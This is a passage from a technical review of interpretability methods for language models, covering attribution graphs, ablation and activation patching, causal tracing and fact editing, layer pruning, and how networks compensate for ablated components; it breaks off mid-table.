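Another measure is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) defines as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error term. The completeness score also partly counts nodes that get some of their input from error terms. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reaches scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets the transcoder vary how it divides its active features between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and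 the completeness score by 0.008.

These two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. A graph could score well on both and still describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses.

### Checking the graphs with interventions

For that reason, Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in "36" changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the size path mostly intact. The 8 in 98 looks like the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. The interventions therefore support the two paths but not a precise account of the last-digit calculation.

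They also ablated every feature on 20 prompts. Influence through all paths predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did, which supports tracing indirect paths. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one.

Part of that agreement is built in, because the experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, as the graphs do, so a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass the test. Checking that effects continue correctly along a path is a harder test. One layer after a change, the replacement model (with its error terms) and the original responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew over later layers, especially in the size of the response, so a short path in a graph has better support than a long one. In the case studies, the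 researchers often picked the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and had to push features well past zero to change the output.

### Whether the features and paths belong to the model

Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs shorter. For one analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter graphs are easier to read but may leave out steps that the model takes. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write the results for both B and C, so the graph shows two direct effects of A and no step from B to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found this in a small logical model whose true mechanism was known. The usual penalty on active features encouraged the omission, because skipping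 B's feature leaves fewer features active. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

Retraining a transcoder can also change its features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of single-layer transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with each pair differing only in its random starting points. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only about 22,000 did. Most of the matched features in the smaller transcoder corresponded to individual neurons in the original MLP. Features that matched neurons also accounted for nearly all of a transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

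So two graphs of the same decision could contain largely different features because of a choice made while training the transcoder. Both graphs might still describe the same computation. But a claim that one specific feature caused the decision may not hold after the transcoder is retrained, even though the model hasn't changed.

One way to avoid this is to use the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through neurons using gradients rather than a learned replacement. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small linear correction to their output. These replacement models matched the original models' predictions more closely than transcoder-based ones did, but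 reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were better at isolating very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases.

Neither choice of units explains why an attention head attended to particular tokens, because the graphs keep the attention patterns fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model probably found it by searching for the word that last followed "Aunt". A July 2025 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added attributions for the attention patterns. The research group OpenMOSS has since replaced the attention layers with interpretable units too, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, can generate the resulting graphs for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

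## Ablating and patching single components

To capture the indirect effects that direct contributions leave out, researchers change a component's output during a run, let the rest of the network compute as usual, and see how the final output changes.

### Choosing a replacement

Later components always need something to read, so ablating a component means choosing a replacement for its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main choices:

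| Method | Replacement | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Later components rely on this output, including any part that never varies |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over the task's prompts | They rely on the part that varies from prompt to prompt |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | The same, but the replacement can also mislead them |
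| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | No constant can do the component's job |

Suppose a head writes 12 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 8 when the second one is. Zero ablation removes the difference between 12 and 8, but also the 10 or so that the head writes on every prompt. Mean ablation writes 10 every time, so it removes only the difference. Resampling writes 12 or 8 at random, so it points to the wrong name half the time. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

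Each of these can take the network outside its normal range of activations. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. This head never writes a value close to zero, and it never writes 10. Resampling uses a value that the head does produce, but that value may be inconsistent with the other heads' outputs for the prompt. An optimal constant may be a value the head never produces, but training selects one that later components handle well.

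Li and Janson separate two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and it can also "spoof" later components by making the prompt look like a different one, or like a mixture that never occurred in training. They prove that optimal ablation does no more damage than any other method whose replacement is independent of the prompt, so any extra damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

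On the name task in GPT-2 small, most of the damage was spoofing. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also scored the components by patching in outputs from matched prompts with different names. Those scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.83 with the ranking from mean ablation and 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation.

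However, optimal ablation can miss components that do the same thing on every prompt. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can supply anything that every prompt in the task needs. A component that always signals "a name comes next" would therefore score close to zero. That is fine for studying how the model chooses between two names, but misleading for studying how it does the whole task.

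### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched prompt, and it can run in either direction. In noising, the analyst copies a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, as in the earlier example with head A, to test whether the behaviour needs the component's clean output. In denoising, the analyst copies the clean output into the corrupted run to test whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour.

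Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can give different results, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding prevents the correct answer. Of these, only the neuron restores the answer when denoised alone, because denoising the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" corrupted.

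The neuron's clean output already reflects the clean computation of everything before it. So a large denoising effect shows that the necessary information is present by that point in the network, but the neuron itself may have done little to produce it.

Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching to ablation because choosing the prompt lets them isolate one piece of information. For "The Colosseum is in", patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the components that handle the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that handle the landmark. Patching also tends to keep activations closer to normal, although the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts.

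The main drawback is the amount of compute required, since every component needs its own run. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the gold standard but note that in large models, researchers mostly rely on gradient estimates, which take less compute.

### Two toy networks

Even a clean intervention can give misleading scores when components interact. Suppose two components have outputs a = 1 and b = 1, and removing a component sets its output to 0. The network y = min(1, a + b) works like an OR gate, and y = ab works like an AND gate.

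| | OR: y = min(1, a + b) | AND: y = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both components | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one component | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of a | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction between a and b | −1 | 1 |

In the OR network, removing either component alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1. In the AND network, removing either component lowers the output by 1, so the two individual effects sum to 2, twice the effect of removing both. Restoring components one at a time gives the opposite pattern. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that noising recovers all the inputs to an AND gate but not to an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. Both methods recover the inputs to a plain sum.

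The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a total among interacting parts. Starting with every component removed, the method restores them one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the OR network, the first component restored gets 1 and the second gets 0, while in the AND network the credits are reversed. Each component therefore has a Shapley value of ½ in both networks.

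Here, Shapley values give the same scores to two networks that respond to removal in opposite ways. Their attractive properties include summing to the total. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which applies them to a network's neurons, also notes that a neuron that never contributes gets zero and that interchangeable neurons get equal scores. Any score that, like Shapley values, divides the total and treats a and b alike must give each ½. Fitting weights to predict the output of every combination, in the style of Shah and colleagues, also gives ½ for each component in both networks.

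Removal effects differ between the two networks, but they don't add up to the total, and in the OR network they make both components look unimportant. So one number per component can't both divide the total and predict the effect of removing that component.

A second kind of number, the interaction, solves the problem for two components. It is the joint effect of a and b minus the sum of their separate effects. In the toy networks, the loss from removing a is its Shapley value plus half the interaction, which gives 0 for OR and 1 for AND. For more components, the Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over different combinations of the others. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses this index to find pairs of features that work together, which have positive values. Redundant pairs and pairs that work against each other both have negative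 values.

This quickly requires a lot of computation. The heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs, and larger groups can interact as well. Exact Shapley values are practical only for a few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide an attention head's patching effect among its three inputs (query, key and value), which requires only eight combinations.

*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removes at most four whole attention or MLP layers at a time and samples only layers close to one another. With 64 such layers, its formula gives 248 combinations instead of about 18 quintillion. This limit means that a layer with four substitutes would still score zero, because at least one substitute would always be present.

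Some methods avoid the problem by assuming that components are nearly independent. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide how much to compress each layer, points out that a single removal test gives the same answer as the Shapley value if a layer's effect does not depend on the other layers. *MinShap* (2026) needs a weaker condition, that if restoring a component has no effect, it still has none after more of the network is restored. The AND network violates even this condition, since restoring a does nothing until b is present.

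### How the metric and the corruption change the result

Analysts must also choose how to corrupt the prompt and how to measure the output. Zhang and Nanda tested both choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In one experiment, they denoised each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts from the name task. To corrupt the prompts, they either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added Gaussian noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

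The table shows how many of the main heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit they detected when they measured the probability of the right name:

| Type of head | Name replaced | Noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the right name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Works against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Steers later heads away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Detects that a name is repeated | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
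| Continues patterns seen earlier in the text | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each corruption detected a different six of the 13 heads. The cut-off exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, since a head just below it counts as undetected.

One of the misses occurred because a probability can't fall below zero. After the name replacement, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. A harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. The logit difference has no such floor, and patching with that metric detected both harmful heads under both corruptions.

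Noise causes a different problem, because it seems to partly break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name put 58% of their attention on it. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the name, these heads attended to the new right answer as usual. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that normally steer them then brought back only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a name swap. Noise also made a helpful head in layer 0 look harmful.

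The position of the corruption matters just as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the repeated one, nearly every combination of methods found all three heads that copy the right name. The results differ because the two corruptions trace different information.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in similar words where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that computing several metrics takes little extra work once the model has run, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone. They advise against using accuracy to explore a model, because it can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change the answer from wrong to right.

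### Causal tracing

The best-known use of denoising is an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called their method causal tracing. For each fact, they ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways:

1. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations.
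2. They ran it again with strong random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run with some of the clean activations restored, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that position had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

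Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while keeping the later MLP outputs at that position fixed at their noisy values. Restoring it in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so its usual effect must have passed through the MLPs. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not reduce the effect similarly. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

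To test this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. On a standard test, ROME's edits worked 99.8% of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked 99.6%, so this score alone is weak evidence of where facts are stored. They relied more on a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts without affecting other subjects, while competing methods did only one or the other.

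How sharply the facts are located depends on the experiment's settings. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of facts. When they added noise to the subject, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and no longer stood out. Restoring several adjacent layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done for the MLPs, also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. If the layers work together, as they may well do, the effect should be attributed to the whole group rather than to its middle layer.

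Li and Janson replaced the noise with a trained constant and got sharper results for attention at the last word of the prompt. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. However, they trained a separate constant for each group of layers to maximise recovery when that group was restored, which could account for some of the higher peak.

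### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already predicted correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer.

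The tracing effect had no useful relationship with editing success. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made, yet edits within those layers still succeeded.

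This first test had little chance of finding a relationship, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three more editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and several other measures of success.

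Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where the information is during a normal run, and that an edit elsewhere can override it. Suppose the MLP in layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to layer 5 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 5 never held the fact. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with pointing to MLPs and to the last word piece of the subject, where edits do work better.

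Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why edits work at many layers. Hase and colleagues' result is mainly evidence against using a fact's tracing score to choose which layer to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located in a model. They used probes to pick the 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. With a standard steering method, editing these 16 heads made the model more truthful, while editing random heads often did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well, and both sets nearly matched fine-tuning the model without restricting the edit to particular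 heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective on their own. Although the study covers one behaviour in one model, it's enough to show that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique location.

More recent studies suggest that traced layers are often decent places to edit but seldom the best. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared ways of choosing the layer on three models and five datasets. On biographical text in GPT-2 XL, one of the hardest cases, editing the traced layer succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 83% for the best single layer for the whole dataset and 89% for the best layer for each fact. The gap was much smaller on the dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced, where the traced layer reached 94% and the best single layer reached 99%. Traced layers also did better than random ones. This fits Hase and colleagues'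 finding that the choice of layer matters a lot and the details of the fact very little.

The relationship also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had dropped. Ablating MLPs identified the same layers as tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream isn't an artifact of the tracing method.

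*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a trade-off in editing traced layers instead of the last three. One score for how well edits generalised rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but a score for leaving other knowledge unchanged fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

The traced layer isn't very stable either. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, and that of the Space Needle to layer 14 or 18. These are only a few examples, but they show that a single trace isn't a reliable way to pick a layer. Averages over many facts can shift too. In *Moir* (2026), which averaged over 100 prompts, the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

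Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, but some now also check the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced facts in Gemma 2 2B and chose layers 3 to 10, and also compared eight candidate ranges by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. That comparison is better evidence than tracing for where to edit, because it tests the edits themselves.

### Scale, noise cancelling and duplicates

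Interventions avoid the problem of scale that made kernel weights hard to interpret. Doubling a component's output and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's function unchanged, and ablating the component has the same effect as before. Zero ablation does, however, depend on an arbitrary offset in the output. Adding 5 to the output and subtracting 5 wherever later components read it also leaves the function unchanged, but replacing the output with zero now has a different effect. Mean ablation and patching avoid this problem because their replacement values also shift by 5.

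Patching can also deal with noise cancelling. In the earlier predictor x₁ − x₂, x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. Suppose the noise is 0.5 in both prompts, and the signal is 1 in the clean prompt and 0 in the corrupted one. Then x₁ falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while x₂ stays at 0.5. Patching x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and patching x₂ changes nothing, so only x₁ gets credit for the signal. Ablation doesn't separate the two. If the noise averages zero, mean ablation of x₂ raises the output from 1 to 1.5, which shows that the predictor uses x₂ but not that x₂ holds no signal. Patching makes this distinction only if both prompts have the same noise.

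Duplicates remain a problem because two components that can each do the whole job form an OR network, and noising either one alone gives it a score of zero. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Voita and colleagues ablated the 48 attention heads of a translation model one at a time in 2019, and removing any one of 18 heads made little difference. Ablating heads one at a time doesn't show which of those 18 were idle and which had a substitute. Sometimes the substitute starts working only after the ablation, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

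Redundancy can also affect which connections a circuit search keeps. Makou and colleagues suggest that when several connections are individually dispensable, small differences in the prompts can determine which ones it keeps. With kernel weights, duplicates often made the scores unstable. Single-component noising can instead give both duplicates a score of zero every time. These scores are perfectly stable, but they don't show that the network needs at least one of the duplicates.

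## Removing whole layers and how later components compensate

Deleting a whole transformer layer and passing the residual stream straight to the next one is equivalent to zero-ablating the layer's heads and MLP together. Several studies in 2024 found that language models could lose many layers this way and still do well on some tests. The deleted layers may have done little, the tests may not have measured what they did, or the rest of the network may have compensated for their loss.

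### Choosing which layers to drop

Trying every combination of layers would take far too many runs, so researchers usually rank the layers with a score computed from the intact model. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, use a score called Block Influence:

Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer

If the similarity is 0.95, the layer scores 0.05. Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores.

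Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a block of adjacent layers instead. To remove n layers, they measure the angle between the stream entering each layer and the stream n layers later, then remove the block where this angle is smallest. They usually "heal" the model afterward with a little fine-tuning.

These scores measure how much a layer changes the residual stream. If a layer barely changes the stream, later layers should receive almost their usual input when it is removed. But a later layer may respond strongly to a small part of the stream, so the scores are only a guess at the effect of removing a layer.

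### What the pruned models could still do

Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the parameters from several models, without any retraining. The table shows three of their tests on Llama 2, a model family from Meta:

| Test | 7B, full | 7B, pruned | 13B, full | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
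| XSum (writing short summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The paper's text gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the pruned 13B model. Across 13 tests, the pruned 7B model kept 86% of the full model's average score, although it could no longer write summaries. The average also includes tests on which the full model's score had little room to fall. On WSC, which has two possible answers, all four full models scored 50%, the same as guessing.

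Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after they had removed about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45–55% in Llama 2. Yet the healed models' error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily from the start, so the removed layers had been contributing to those predictions.

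Accuracy can fail to reveal a layer's contribution because it changes only when the right answer loses its lead. If the lead is 3 logits and each deleted layer reduces it by 0.2, the answer stays right through the first 14 deletions, ties with its rival at the 15th, and becomes wrong at the 16th.

Healing also affects what the results mean, because a healed model shows what the remaining layers can do after more training, which may differ from what they did before. Gromov and colleagues tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, this did much worse than choosing the block by angle, but with healing the two methods did about equally well.

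In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, unless the change involved the first layer, which was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the later layers receive input unlike anything in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

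Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of these layers matters less than their presence. The last layer is often important too. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 7.6 to 13.4. Men and colleagues attributed nearly all of this increase to the layer's MLP, because deleting only its attention heads raised perplexity to 7.65.

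### Reasoning and long answers

Gromov and colleagues found that these results did not hold for every task. Llama 2 70B got worse at HellaSwag and at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as soon as they removed any layers. To check whether errors were building up over longer answers, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed flat at first as they removed layers, which suggested that answer length was not the problem. They concluded that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

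However, that is a weak test of long answers, because the full model scored about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning and 69% when it didn't. If the written reasoning wasn't helping, damaging it might not lower the score much.

Later work found that removing layers easily disrupts long answers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examined models that had lost one or two layers. In one maths problem, a pruned model found the right candidate early on, but then repeatedly expressed doubt about it and rechecked cases it had already ruled out. Giving the pruned models more time to reason no longer reliably improved their answers. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) describes similar failures with two methods that skip layers as the model runs. Even at a pruning ratio of 20%, reasoning models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

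*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time. For some layers, this sharply lowered scores on GSM8K or on HumanEval+, a coding test. The critical layers differed between Qwen and Mistral models and between tasks. Summarization scores on XSum stayed largely stable. This is compatible with the collapse in the table above because Men and colleagues removed many more layers.

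Removing many layers has little effect on performance in some multiple-choice tests, but removing a single layer can greatly reduce performance in mathematics, code or long chains of reasoning.

### How the measure changes the ranking

The choice of test can also decide which layers look important. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) found that models scored zero on GSM8K and HumanEval after it deleted or inserted layers, so it ranked the layers on two multiple-choice tests instead and found the early layers most important. A test can't rank layers if every deletion reduces the score to zero, and a ranking from other tests may not apply to mathematics or code.

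Men and colleagues compared several ways of ranking layers for deletion, and Block Influence did best overall. Another method, which always deletes the deepest layers first, did well on MMLU but relatively badly on perplexity.

The usual finding that deep layers are the most expendable doesn't hold for every model either. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) deleted single layers from two deep models that differed in where they apply normalisation. In both models, after the first layer, deleting a deeper layer raised perplexity more, so the shallow layers were more expendable. Men and colleagues also measured perplexity after single deletions, but found the opposite pattern in Llama 2 7B. The disagreement may therefore come from the models rather than the measure.

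A layer can also matter for one purpose but not another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped each layer and measured the effect on every later one. Nearly all layers seemed important for predicting the current token, but those in the second half of the network depended very little on one another and mostly adjusted the output directly. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that models underuse their depth, but reported that its measures were somewhat unstable.

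Block Influence can be very stable. *From LLMs to LRMs* computed it on two datasets, and the 15 lowest-scoring layers were the same on both, in almost the same order. But this stability doesn't make the scores faithful, because a layer that always changes the stream only slightly may still be necessary for solving a maths problem.

### Repair after an ablation

Even on a suitable test, a small drop in performance doesn't show that the deleted part had no effect in the intact model. Other components may have taken over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do on the name task. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even without any ablation. The heads also start copying names if a researcher gives them the residual stream that the usual copying heads receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both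 groups respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads normally respond first and add a signal that the name has been copied.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation by comparing each layer's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, tracking the logit of the model's top answer. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP in turn by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts, then recorded how every later layer's direct contribution changed.

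McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would do, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less after the ablation.

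In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. If an attention layer contributed 2 logits, for example, ablating it would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. The size of the direct contribution predicted the compensation best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation. But at that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the answer's logit less, and hardly any came from other attention layers raising it more.

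Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But this model compensates even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward a network for being robust.

### Single heads and the effect of normalisation

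Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated heads in models from several families, mostly on a million tokens of training text. For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most.

For many heads in later layers, the network restored some of the head's contribution after it was ablated, but the amount varied a lot. For the same head, the network might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another, which improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relationship to the effect of ablation.

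Part of the repair happened without any later head or MLP changing its output. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller factor and everything left in it counts for more. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

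Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the normalisation factor has therefore restored 0.29 of the 0.5 logits, more than half.

Rushing and Nanda estimate the size of this effect at around 30%, but they describe it in one place as 30% of the head's direct contribution and in another as up to 30% of the repair. If the network restores 0.6 of a contribution of 1, the effect is 0.3 by the first description and at most 0.18 by the second. They call the figure a rough indication that the effect exists, not a precise measurement.

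The rest of the repair came from later components, including some MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons could have large effects. For one head in Llama 7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

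### Released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to repair the damage from an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component, and that the ablation only removes what they were opposing.

Four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false".

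Instead of deleting a core neuron, they varied its signal by a dose, λ. Suppose the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, λ = 1 leaves it at 8, λ = 0 sets it to the midpoint of 5, and λ = −1 sets it to 2. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the value it took on the partner statement. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that

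contribution = own + γλ

Here, own is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the signal changes that contribution. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, mostly single neurons, and found a γ reliably different from zero for 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the components respond smoothly within the tested range rather than switching on when the signal disappears, but it doesn't show that a straight line fits better than other smooth curves. They chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the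 proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

The dose may also help explain why compensation looks so noisy. Setting the example neuron to zero gives λ = −1.67 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap, but λ = 1.67 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. The same ablation therefore has different effects on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies with controlled doses, so it is unclear how much of the noise this explains.

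The word "opposition" needs care, because a negative γ doesn't mean that the component opposes the right answer on an ordinary run. These invented components show the difference:

| Component | Own | γ | Contribution on the clean run (λ = 1) | Contribution without the core's signal (λ = 0) |
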